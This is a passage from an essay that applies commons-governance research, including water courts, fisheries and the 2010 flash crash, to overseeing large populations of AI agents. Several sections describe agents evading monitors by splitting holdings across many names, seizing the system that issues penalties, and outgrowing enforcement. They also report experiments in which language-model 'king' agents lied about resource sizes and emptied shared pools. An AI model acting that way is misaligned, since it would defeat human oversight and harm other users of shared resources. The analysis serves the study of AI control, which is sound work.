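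The fifth step is clever because a left-bank syndic gains nothing by protecting a right-bank farmer and doesn't have to live next door to him. Unlike the bribed officials who oversaw the South Indian canals, Valencia's upper layer has no stake in the case, so it can judge it better than the lower layer could. But the upper layer does not detect thefts, so it never hears about one that the guard and the neighbours all miss.

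The court can also try canal employees, syndics and outsiders who damage the canals. If an outsider doesn't appear, the court can still convict him, and the victim can then use the conviction as evidence when suing for damages in an ordinary court.

### What the state supplied

That last step isn't the only one that relies on the Spanish legal system. King James I gave Valencia's irrigators the right to take water by their old customs soon after he captured the city in the 1230s. In 1250 he gave them the right to impose and collect the customary penalties, which Fairén Guillén regards as the origin of the court's authority. A government decree confirmed the court's independence in 1932, and a 1985 law recognised it as a traditional court under Spain's constitution. Disputes about who owns water rights, rather than who took water, go to the ordinary courts.

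The state also settles disputes that the court cannot. The Moncada canal draws on the same river but is not part of the court, so when the court and the canal's head disagree about how to share the water, the state's Water Commissioner decides. Much of the court's other business now concerns releases from an upstream reservoir that no group of farmers controls alone.

Other commons that people describe as self-governed depended much more on the state. Kumaon's forest councils operate under rules that the colonial government issued in 1931. At Wolong, the administration drew the boundaries, formed the groups, paid them, inspected their work and docked their pay, while the households decided how to patrol. At Puerto Peñasco, the divers' reserves collapsed when the divers had no legal right to turn outsiders away.

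The Spanish state mostly gave the farmers permission and then left them alone, so it shouldn't get the credit for their success. The Chinese administration did much of the governing itself. But in every case, the users either had a stronger authority to back their rules or suffered from the lack of one. An operator is that authority for its own agents because it can cut off their access at any time. When agents belong to different operators, no single operator has that power over all of them.

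### Which principles survive the change of scale

*Design principles for global commons* (Stern, 2011) examines the same problem for climate, oceans and new technologies. It begins with six ways Ostrom's cases were easier. They were local, and most had at most a few thousand users. The users knew they were depleting the resource because they were taking it deliberately. They suffered from the damage themselves, shared a culture, and could learn from their mistakes because a forest or fishery recovers within a lifetime. None of this holds for the atmosphere, where billions of people do damage as a side effect of activities such as driving to work, and much of the harm falls on people not yet born.

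Stern then goes through the eight principles for both global resources and the hazards of new technologies, which people also share whether or not they profit from the technologies.

| Principle | Does it carry over? | Stern's change or main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | No | Nobody can usefully draw a line around the users of the atmosphere. |
| 2. Fit with local conditions | Possibly | Rules can still fit some basic facts, such as how long carbon dioxide lasts. |
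| 3. Collective choice | Yes, reworded | Everyone affected needs a meaningful part, including people who use nothing. |
| 4. Monitoring | Yes, reworded | Monitors must be independent of the users and answer to everyone affected. |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Yes | Offenders and victims may live under different governments. |
| 6. Conflict resolution | Yes | The parties share no political system, and some live in different centuries. |
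| 7. Right to organise | Yes, reworded | Higher authorities must supply knowledge and resources as well as permission. |
| 8. Nesting | Yes | Lower bodies may push their costs onto outsiders. |

The fourth row departs from Ostrom's cases, where the monitors were often users themselves. Stern's reason is that the heaviest users of a global resource have an incentive to under-report their use.

Stern adds four principles for large commons: funding research into how the resource works, having scientists deliberate with the people affected, including in the rules a plan for revising them, and sharing the work among several kinds of institution. He also notes that a body with no legal power can sometimes influence even multinational companies by publicising who behaves well or badly, because customers and investors notice.

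An earlier paper, *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, however, argues that the underlying logic is the same at both levels. It also warns that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the cooperation local groups have already achieved.

AI agents fall on both sides of Stern's divide. One company's agents on a shared cluster resemble a village on most of his six points, since they draw on one pool, feel any shortage directly and follow rules set by a single operator. Agents from many companies on the open web are more like drivers. An agent that sends a website 10,000 requests may unintentionally slow the site for others, and neither the agent nor its operator will notice.

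Agents are easier to govern than the atmosphere in two ways, though. A server can refuse requests that lack a valid credential, so boundaries are at least possible. It is also much easier to learn what works, because an operator can run the same population a hundred times under different rules, which no one can do with the climate.

### Hundreds of agents without any institution

Researchers have begun to run populations of that size. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program that played the game. This kept the cost down because the model didn't have to be called in every round. They told each model to be either collective-minded or selfish, using several synonyms for each. They collected 512 programs per attitude from each of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5,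 Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) in each of three games, or 9,216 in all.

One game modeled a common-pool resource. In each of 20 rounds, a player took either a modest share of the stock or twice as much. If everyone took the modest share, half the stock remained and the stock grew back completely. If everyone took double, nothing remained and the game was effectively over. Players could not talk to or punish one another, and they knew only how many others had taken the modest share in the previous round.

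Willis and colleagues first mixed collective and selfish programs from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They scored each group from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. With Claude and GPT, all-collective groups did well in the resource game at every size. Gemini looked the safest in groups of four, where its programs did well whatever the mixture, but at 64 players even its all-collective group scored only 50%. This may be because Gemini's collective programs held back less often than the other models' did.

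In a second experiment, 512 simulated users repeatedly formed groups and played. Each user sometimes copied the model and attitude of another user who had earned more. After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on group size.

| Game | Score in groups of 4 | Score in groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |
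| Contributions to a common pot | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Averting a disaster if half contribute | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |

Small groups protect cooperation partly through luck. If half the population is collective-minded, about one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of collective-minded users. Those groups do well, and others copy their members. The chance that a random group of 64 is entirely collective-minded is about one in 18 billion billion, so groups that large almost never provide an example worth copying.

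The games also make selfishness more tempting as groups grow. One player who takes double leaves the stock 16% lower at the start of the next round in a group of four, but less than 1% lower in a group of 64. In the contribution game, a unit put into the pot returns half a unit to the giver in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of diluted incentives than about whether agents get confused or careless in a crowd. The dilution is realistic, though, because an agent that shares a request quota with 63 others also bears only a small part of the delay it causes.

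The agents had no monitors, penalties or means of communication, so the experiment measures the problem but does not test a remedy. The programs could not be revised during play, and the models are small. Willis and colleagues also found that the outcome depended on how strongly users favoured successful peers, although larger groups always carried more risk. Based on the table, an operator could give every four agents a small pool of their own, as the Alpine communities did with their pastures. This would leave some capacity idle, because a pool whose agents have nothing to do cannot help the one next to it.

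### Three tiers of oversight

When agents have to share one large pool or market, somebody must oversee all of it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, propose three tiers for markets in which AI agents trade:

- AI overseers watch the market as it runs. They enforce simple rules automatically and flag signs of fraud, manipulation or wider instability.
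- Automated adjudicators take the flagged cases. They can freeze an account or a transaction for a while and collect the relevant records.
- Human experts review only the cases that are unusually complex, new or important.

The arrangement relies on records that nobody can alter and on logs in a standard format, so that a person or a program can work out what went wrong. Regulators outside the arrangement could cancel an agent's credentials and perhaps ban dealings with unregistered agents. Tomašev and colleagues would also let the law treat a coordinated set of agents as one body, much like a company, when nobody can say which agent is to blame.

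The DeepMind proposal has layers like Valencia's, but it sends a case up because the case is difficult, whereas Valencia's layers correspond to groups of users and a case goes up so that people without a stake can judge it. Neither the agents nor the people they represent elect the proposal's overseers and adjudicators, who are appointed from above. If the same company supplies the traders, the overseers and the adjudicators, perhaps all from one model, two of the three tiers may share a blind spot. A market could easily adopt Valencia's fifth step by requiring the adjudicator to run on a different company's model from the agents in the dispute.

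Human review is the tier with the least capacity. Suppose 10,000 agents each take 1,000 actions a day, the overseers flag one action in 1,000, and the adjudicators send one flagged case in 100 to human reviewers. That makes 100 cases a day, which seven reviewers can handle if each case takes half an hour. With a million agents, the same filters would send up 10,000 cases a day, enough to occupy 625 reviewers. The operator will be tempted to tighten the filters instead of adding reviewers, but no human will see the offences that the filters wrongly dismiss. A sensible precaution would be to send the reviewers a random sample of dismissed cases too.

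Human reviewers could still hear appeals, which Valencia's court cannot. The farmers gave up appeals because a delay would kill the crop. A temporary freeze stops an agent at once, and for many tasks the agent loses little by waiting a few hours for a hearing. The automated tiers can therefore act first and let a person correct their mistakes, as long as the freeze is short and the offence was worth stopping.

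### Disputes between platforms

All of this assumes that one body runs the whole market, like the single sovereign Thomas Hobbes thought would cure disorder. In *Who governs the swarm?*, the network scientist Andrea Baronchelli (2026) predicts instead that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly and that nobody will be able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in financial markets.

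Part of his argument concerns harm that no single agent causes. He and his colleagues had language-model agents play a game in which two partners earned a reward for choosing the same name. Whole populations came to favour one name strongly, even when the agents showed no preference for it individually, so a platform that inspected each agent separately would have missed the bias. If such a convention formed among the agents of five companies and disadvantaged some people, each company could truthfully report that its agents had followed the rules.

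People may also fail to notice that they have been harmed. In December 2025, Anthropic let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees. Some runs randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. People with the stronger model got better prices, and in two simulated runs the same broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker. Yet people with the weaker model rated their deals almost exactly as fair as the others did. Valencia's court depends on guards and neighbours to bring complaints, and people who don't know they got a worse deal will bring very few.

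A platform also cannot solve the problem by making its own agents behave well. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, the other ten keep fishing and return with a full catch, and fewer captains heed the next warning. If one company's agents respect a website's limits and another's ignore them, the first company's customers get slower service and may leave.

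The platforms could agree to judge one another's disputes. If an agent from company A harmed one from company B, company C would decide the case, just as judges from the left bank in Valencia decide cases from the right. But the farmers on Valencia's eight canals do not compete for customers, whereas a handful of large AI firms compete for nearly all of theirs. Company C might want to rule against its strongest rival, or go easy on A hoping for the same favour later. And if A ignored the ruling, C could do little except refuse to deal with A's agents.

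Valencia's farmers faced this problem with the Moncada canal, which was outside their court's jurisdiction, and the Water Commissioner provided the authority their court lacked. Between AI platforms, that layer would also have to be human, either a court, a regulator, or an arbitrator whose rulings a court will enforce. It would need power over every platform involved, including foreign ones, and access to records that the platforms did not select. It would not have to monitor agents itself, because programs can detect most offences and each platform can punish its own agents for ordinary ones. But a platform that rejects a ruling will respond only to somebody who can fine it or exclude it from a market.

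## Speed: offenders who grow too strong before penalties take effect

A regulator with power over every platform could still act too late. Dietz and colleagues list five conditions that make a commons easier to govern, and one is that the resource, the number of users, their technology and the economy around them change only moderately. They compare governance to a race, because rules stop working as circumstances change and people learn to evade them. An operator can start a thousand new agents in an afternoon, whereas the villages Ostrom studied had generations to adjust their rules.

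### Sea urchins, one coast after another

Sea urchin roe is a delicacy in Japan, and when urchins became scarce there, buyers looked abroad. The trade spread to Korea, Washington and Oregon, Mexico, California, Chile, Alaska and British Columbia, and Russia, and finally to Maine and Atlantic Canada, according to *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons* (Johnson, Wilson and colleagues). *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources* (Berkes, Hughes and colleagues, 2006) argued that such exploitation can deplete a stock faster than the authorities can respond. The term "roving bandits" comes from the economist Mancur Olson. It covers distant harvesters and markets, which have no tie to a place that would give them a reason to conserve it, as UMaine's *Report Examines Threat of "Roving Bandits" to Local Fisheries* explains.

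California's red sea urchin catch peaked at 23,577 tonnes in 1988 and had fallen to 10,086 by 1995 (Hendrix, *The California Red Sea Urchin, Strongylocentrotus franciscanus, Fishery*). The world sea urchin catch peaked at 120,306 tonnes in 1995 and fell by a quarter within three years (Andrew, Agatsuma and colleagues, *Status and management of world sea urchin fisheries*, 2002). The evidence for Japan is less clear. Johnson and colleagues say its stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, but Global Seafood Alliance's *Groundwork to develop large-scale production techniques has been completed* reports that the catch peaked at 27,500 tonnes in the late 1960s and then stayed between 20,000 and 27,000 tonnes a year for two decades.

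Buyers reached Maine in 1987. *Over the Brink* (Hunter, 2022), a history from the state's fisheries department, shows how far the rules lagged behind the catch.

| Season or year | Catch in tonnes | What the state did |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 | 1,800 | It set almost no limits on who could fish, where or how much. |
| 1991–92 | 8,900 | It had proposed a closed season and gear limits in 1990, then dropped them. |
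| 1992–93 | 17,800 | It dropped similar proposals in 1992, then passed its first limits in spring 1993. |
| 1994 | 17,200 | It stopped issuing new licences and split the coast into two zones. |
| 1996 | 11,700 | It gave an advisory council of fishers and scientists a formal role. |
| 2021–22 | 383 | It kept strict limits on about 100 remaining fishers. |

The catch grew almost tenfold in five seasons, doubling about every 18 months. The state took three years to get from its first proposal to its first limits, long enough for the catch to double twice.

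Few people had wanted the state to hurry. Lobster fishers hated urchins, which ate their bait and damaged their traps, and some industry leaders said that nobody could ever wipe the urchins out. The department had no stock estimate to counter that claim. Hunter suggests that lawmakers may have started to take the fishery seriously only after four divers drowned within four months in 1993.

When monitoring finally began, it made the urchin stock look healthier than it was. The department used the catch per hour of diving to estimate how many urchins were left. In western Maine this figure rose in 1998 and stayed up for three seasons, although the stock was declining. One likely reason is that the least successful divers were quitting, which raised the average. By 2004, according to Fishermen's Voice's *Gold Rush To Big Bust*, a new estimate showed that stocks had fallen by 90% in the west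 and 80% in the east.

The name "roving bandits" is a little misleading here, because many of the divers worked from Maine lobster boats, while the demand came from abroad. Keeping foreign boats out would not have saved the urchins. Maine lacked a limit on its own urchin fishers, though its lobster fishery had one. Dietz and colleagues report that lobster fishers' formal and informal rules had shaped state law and that compliance was very high. They think these rules probably prevented the fishery's destruction, though not that the rules caused the sharp rise in lobster catches after 1986. Lobsters and urchins differ in many ways, so the comparison is not a clean test, but it supports the conclusion of Berkes and colleagues, reproduced in Biopolitical's *Marine resources and property rights* (2006), that restraining institutions have to exist before the resource is at risk.

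The trade in sea cucumbers, which Chinese diners eat dried, later spread even faster. In *Contagious exploitation of marine resources*, Eriksson, Osterblom and colleagues (2015) counted 35 countries supplying Hong Kong in 1996 and 83 in 2011. By 2011 the ten largest suppliers of 1996 were selling 45% less, but new suppliers made up the difference, so the total did not reveal the decline. The strength of a country's government did not predict whether the trade would reach it. Something similar could happen if AI agents suddenly find a use for an online service or archive that nobody has thought of rationing.

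### How much time the enforcers have

A short calculation gives a rough limit on how slow enforcement can be. Let *s*₀ be the offender's share of the resource when it starts to break the rules, and let *τ* (tau) be the time in which its holdings double. Let *s*\* be the share above which the others together can no longer punish or exclude it, so that it has become a dominant agent. If the total resource stays the same size, the offender's share after a time *t* is

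*s*₀ × 2^(*t*/*τ*)

This reaches *s*\* after log₂(*s*\*/*s*₀) doublings. The enforcement lag *L*, the time from the offence to the moment a penalty stops the offender, therefore has to satisfy

*L* < *τ* × log₂(*s*\*/*s*₀)

An offender that starts with 0.1% of the resource must grow 100-fold to reach the 10% threshold, which takes 6.6 doublings. The table gives the time available for several doubling times. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from measurements of real agents.

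| Doubling time | Starting share 0.01% | Starting share 0.1% | Starting share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 299 days | 199 days | 100 days |
| 1 day | 10 days | 6.6 days | 3.3 days |
| 6 hours | 60 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours |
| 10 minutes | 100 minutes | 66 minutes | 33 minutes |

A village council that meets once a month could deal with most offenders in the first row and none in the others. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI first saw signs of the agents' activity about seven weeks before it discovered how extensive that activity was. That delay would fit within 199 days but not within 40 hours.

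Slowing the offender's growth helps much more than raising the threshold at which it becomes too large to punish. Raising that threshold from 10% to 20% of the resource would give the enforcers only one extra doubling time, as would catching the offender when it is half as large. But if its holdings take twice as long to double, the enforcers have twice as long to act. If an operator let no agent's allowance grow by more than 10% a week without approval, an agent growing at that limit would need about 48 weeks to get from 0.1% to 10% of the resource.

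### A ladder against the clock

Each step in a series of graduated sanctions uses up some of the available time. Suppose an offender starts with holdings of 0.1% and doubles them every six hours. Each new penalty comes 12 hours after the last, which allows time for another offence, its discovery and a decision.

| Hours since the start | Penalty | Offender's share if it doubles every 6 hours | Offender's share if it doubles every 30 days |
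|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Warning | 0.4% | 0.101% |
| 24 | Small fine | 1.6% | 0.102% |
| 36 | Large fine | 6.4% | 0.104% |
| 48 | Suspension | 25.6% | 0.105% |

The fast offender passes 10% after 40 hours, eight hours before the suspension, while the slow one has hardly grown. Each step would have to take less than ten hours for the suspension to reach the fast offender in time. If monitors catch only half of the offences, as in the four-offence ladder described earlier, the steps come 24 hours apart on average, and even the small fine tends to arrive too late.

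The table does not account for any delay that warnings and fines might cause the offender. A fine that takes half its holdings would set it back by one doubling, or six hours, and a fine that takes 90% would set it back by about 20 hours. Another drawback of delayed restitution is that a fixed amount becomes a smaller share of the offender's holdings as they grow. An amount equal to everything the offender held at the start is only a quarter of its holdings 12 hours later.

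Real offenders are unlikely to grow this steadily. The easiest gains usually run out first. Maine's urchin catch, for example, rose for five seasons and then fell. Growth can also be sudden. An agent that gets an administrator's password might go from controlling 0.1% of a cluster to controlling all of it, and the formula would then greatly overestimate how much time enforcers have.

The formula also assumes that the other agents do nothing. They could refuse to deal with the offender, change their passwords or ask the operator to freeze their accounts, any of which would slow it down. But the offender could also spread its holdings over 100 names, and each name would look harmless until the combined share was already large.

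The threshold depends on who does the punishing. An operator that can switch off a cluster can punish an agent that holds 90% of it, so *s*\* is close to 100% as long as the switch works. Among agents of rival companies with no common authority, *s*\* could be well below 10%, because the others would first have to agree to act together. It may also drop as the offender grows, since the offender's gains leave less for the agents that would have to punish it. The formula is therefore most useful for checking whether enforcement is roughly fast enough, because the exact threshold hardly matters if the offender grows hourly and the enforcers meet monthly.

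### When there is no second offence

A light first penalty can influence only what the offender does next, so it comes too late if the first offence is irreversible. For example, Johnson and colleagues describe how seaweed grew back along large parts of the Maine coast once the urchins were gone. The seaweed sheltered crabs, which then prevented young urchins from establishing themselves. Limits on fishing could no longer restore the old stock there.

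A decisive offence causes a further problem because it puts the offender beyond the reach of penalties. Suppose an agent could gain 1,000 by taking over the system that issues penalties, and the rules set a penalty of 20,000 for doing so. An agent that succeeds escapes the penalty, so the deterrence condition should count only the chance of catching it during the attempt. If monitors catch one attempt in 25, the expected gain is 960 and the expected penalty is 800, so the attempt is worth making. Doubling the penalty would deter an agent that weighs these averages, but not one that expects to succeed or does not care about penalties.

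Ostrom's principle allows a severe penalty for a serious first offence, but that penalty would also fall on honest agents that made a mistake. One option is to base penalties on how close an agent has come to a decisive offence. For example, an agent that tries to reach a system it is not authorised to use could lose some access while the attempt is still harmless. Another option is to freeze the agent automatically, as in the DeepMind proposal for agent markets, before anyone decides whether to punish it.

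### Five seconds in May 2010

Financial markets have used automatic stops for years. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official findings. Between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. Buyers were disappearing, and orders to buy a large fund that tracks the same index had shrunk to a quarter of their morning level.

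At 2:45:28, a program at CME Group's exchange stopped all trading in E-Mini contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the fund manager's program went on selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but a committee advising the regulators also thought it had worked well. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the committee added that five seconds might be too short if major news were moving the market.

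The pause could be so quick because the program only had to detect a dangerous market movement, not find out who had caused it or whether they had broken a rule. Everything that required a human decision took much longer.

| Response | Who or what decided | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in E-Mini trading | A program | 5 seconds |
| Halt in a single share, under a rule from June 2010 | A program | 5 minutes |
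| Cancellation of trades at absurd prices | Officials of the exchanges | After the market closed that day |
| Preliminary report on the causes | Regulators' staff | 12 days |
| Full report | Regulators' staff | Nearly 5 months |

The cancellations show why human judgement is slow even when everyone is in a hurry. Some shares had sold for a penny or less, and officials from each exchange had to agree on a common standard for cancelling trades. According to the SEC, which regulates share trading, they chose to cancel those made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. The cancellations affected 286 securities, but anyone who had sold at a 59% loss had to accept it.

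Such rescues can also make the next crisis worse. Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned from the Flash Crash* quotes the official report's warning that traders who do not know which trades will stand may be less willing to buy and sell. Many firms also had their own automatic pauses, and their staff had to assess the risks before trading resumed. A firm that stops trading protects itself but leaves fewer buyers for everyone else. If many AI agents stopped at once, they could likewise delay work that other agents depend on.

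Stops also have to trigger at the right level and cover every place the offender could go. The US already had market-wide halts in May 2010, but the fall was not large enough to set them off. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the new rule, which stops trading in a share on all US markets at once if its price moves by 10% within five minutes. A halt on one exchange alone would let the selling continue on the others, much as the villagers in Uganda apparently moved their cutting to less closely watched forest.

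For AI agents, the equivalent would be a program that freezes an agent whose use of a resource rises unusually fast. It could act within seconds, as Wikipedia's ClueBot NG does when it reverses an edit. But the five-second pause in 2010 worked because other traders used it to return to the market. An agent deliberately taking more than its share would wait out the pause and carry on. To stop it, the freeze has to last until somebody has decided what to do with the agent, and a longer freeze does more harm when it is a mistake.

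Suppose a population of 10,000 agents contains one offender, and the program freezes the offender along with 1% of the honest agents, or about 100. If the freeze lasts five seconds, the honest agents lose a little over eight minutes in total. If they have to wait 12 hours for a person to review them, they lose 1,200 hours. The operator will then be tempted to make the program less sensitive, and a cautious offender could grow just slowly enough to avoid setting it off.

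If a freeze really stops the offender's growth, the enforcement lag in the earlier formula ends when the freeze takes effect, and people can take days to decide what to do next. Where a full stop would do too much harm, the program could instead hold the agent at its current allowance, so that an honest agent could keep working while people decide. Neither measure helps against an agent that has already moved to machines the operator does not control.

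### Bosses and kings

An agent that grows too strong before penalties take effect becomes dominant, and experiments give some idea of what happens to the commons next. In *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) put 280 students into anonymous groups of four, and each group played one round. In one set of games, the group shared a pool of $120. Each player could take up to $30, but every $3 taken was worth only $1 to the taker, and the players split what was left equally. If nobody took anything, each earned $30. If everybody took the maximum, each earned $10. Taking $3 still left the taker 25 cents better off, while the other three lost a total of $2.25.

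In some groups one player, the boss, saw what the others had taken and then chose an amount up to the same $30 limit. In others, the last player, the king, could take everything that remained. Groups with a boss earned slightly less than groups of equals, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Groups with a king earned significantly less and came close to the worst possible result.

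The king was only part of the reason, because the three players who chose first also took more when they knew a king would follow. On average, each left $13.41 of the $30 they could have taken, so the king had about $70 to take from. Cox and colleagues report that kings took $18.16 on average, but judging by the scale of their chart, this appears to mean $18.16 more than the ordinary limit of $30, or about $48.

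Kings behaved better in a second version with the same possible payoffs. Players started with their own money and chose how much to put into a shared fund, and the king could take from what they had put in. Kings took $0.63 on average. People seem more reluctant to take what others have given than what others have left in place. The result suggests that even an unpunished ruler may respect some limits, at least among students who play once for small sums.

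Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, turned the shared-pool game into a simulation for language-model agents. Four copies of one model played for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they left in the pool doubled before the next round, up to $120, and the pool collapsed if less than $12 remained. Each agent's earnings in a round followed the same formula as in the human experiment. Borah also added a version in which only the king saw the true size of the pool and announced a possibly false figure to the others. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models, with five runs in each condition.

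| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the size of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across these six models, survival was on average 53% lower with a boss and 77% lower with a king than in groups of equals. Across all eleven, it was 34.5% and 72.7% lower. The role names do not explain this, because the results hardly changed when Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

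Emptying the pool was also against the king's own interests. If the other three agents take $15 each and leave $75, a king that takes all of it earns $25 and ends the game. A king that takes nothing earns $18.75 and the pool recovers, so if all four agents repeat these choices, the king will have earned $225 after 12 rounds. As king, GPT-4o-mini took 96% of what was left on average, and its pool lasted about one round. Yet in a separate test, the same model chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions. Newer models do not always do better, since GPT-5 lost the pool in every run with a king and the older GPT-4o never did. Gemini 3.1 Flash, one of the five models not in the table, also kept the pool going in every run with an ordinary king.

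Borah describes GPT-4o as the closest to human kings because it took $17.40 in the first round, compared with $18.16 for people. If people actually took about $48, that comparison is wrong, and four of the six models took much less than people in the first round. But the human kings played only one round, so they had no future earnings to protect.

As in the human experiment, some of the weaker players also took more when they faced a king. GPT-5's ordinary agents exceeded their fair share in 8% of decisions among equals and in 64% under a king. In their written reasoning, they often treated restraint as pointless if the king could take whatever they left. The divers of Puerto Peñasco had reasoned similarly once outsiders arrived.

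Control over information did further damage. Kings that could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, and GPT-4o did so every time. Most models understated the pool, which encouraged the others to take less and leave more for the king. A dominant agent that controls the records can therefore defeat monitoring as well as punishment. Exposing the lie would not have been enough to prevent collapse. In a separate test, o4-mini spotted every false announcement, but its groups still collapsed, usually in the first round.

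None of these agents could punish the ruler, talk to one another or form an alliance. Borah also gave the ruler its power at the start instead of letting it grow. The simulation therefore shows what can happen once enforcement is no longer possible, but not whether earlier penalties would have kept a dominant agent from emerging.

Comparing bosses with kings does show the value of a fixed limit. Both moved last and saw what the others had taken, but only the boss was limited to $30. GPT-5's groups always survived with that limit and never survived without it. Nobody had to catch or punish the boss, so there was no enforcement lag. Even that limit was generous, since four agents taking $30 each would have emptied the pool. With a limit of $15 each, at least $60 would have remained after each round and grown back to $120, so no agent could have destroyed the pool. Such a limit has to be in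 place before the agents start, and it holds only if no agent can change it or collect several shares under different names.
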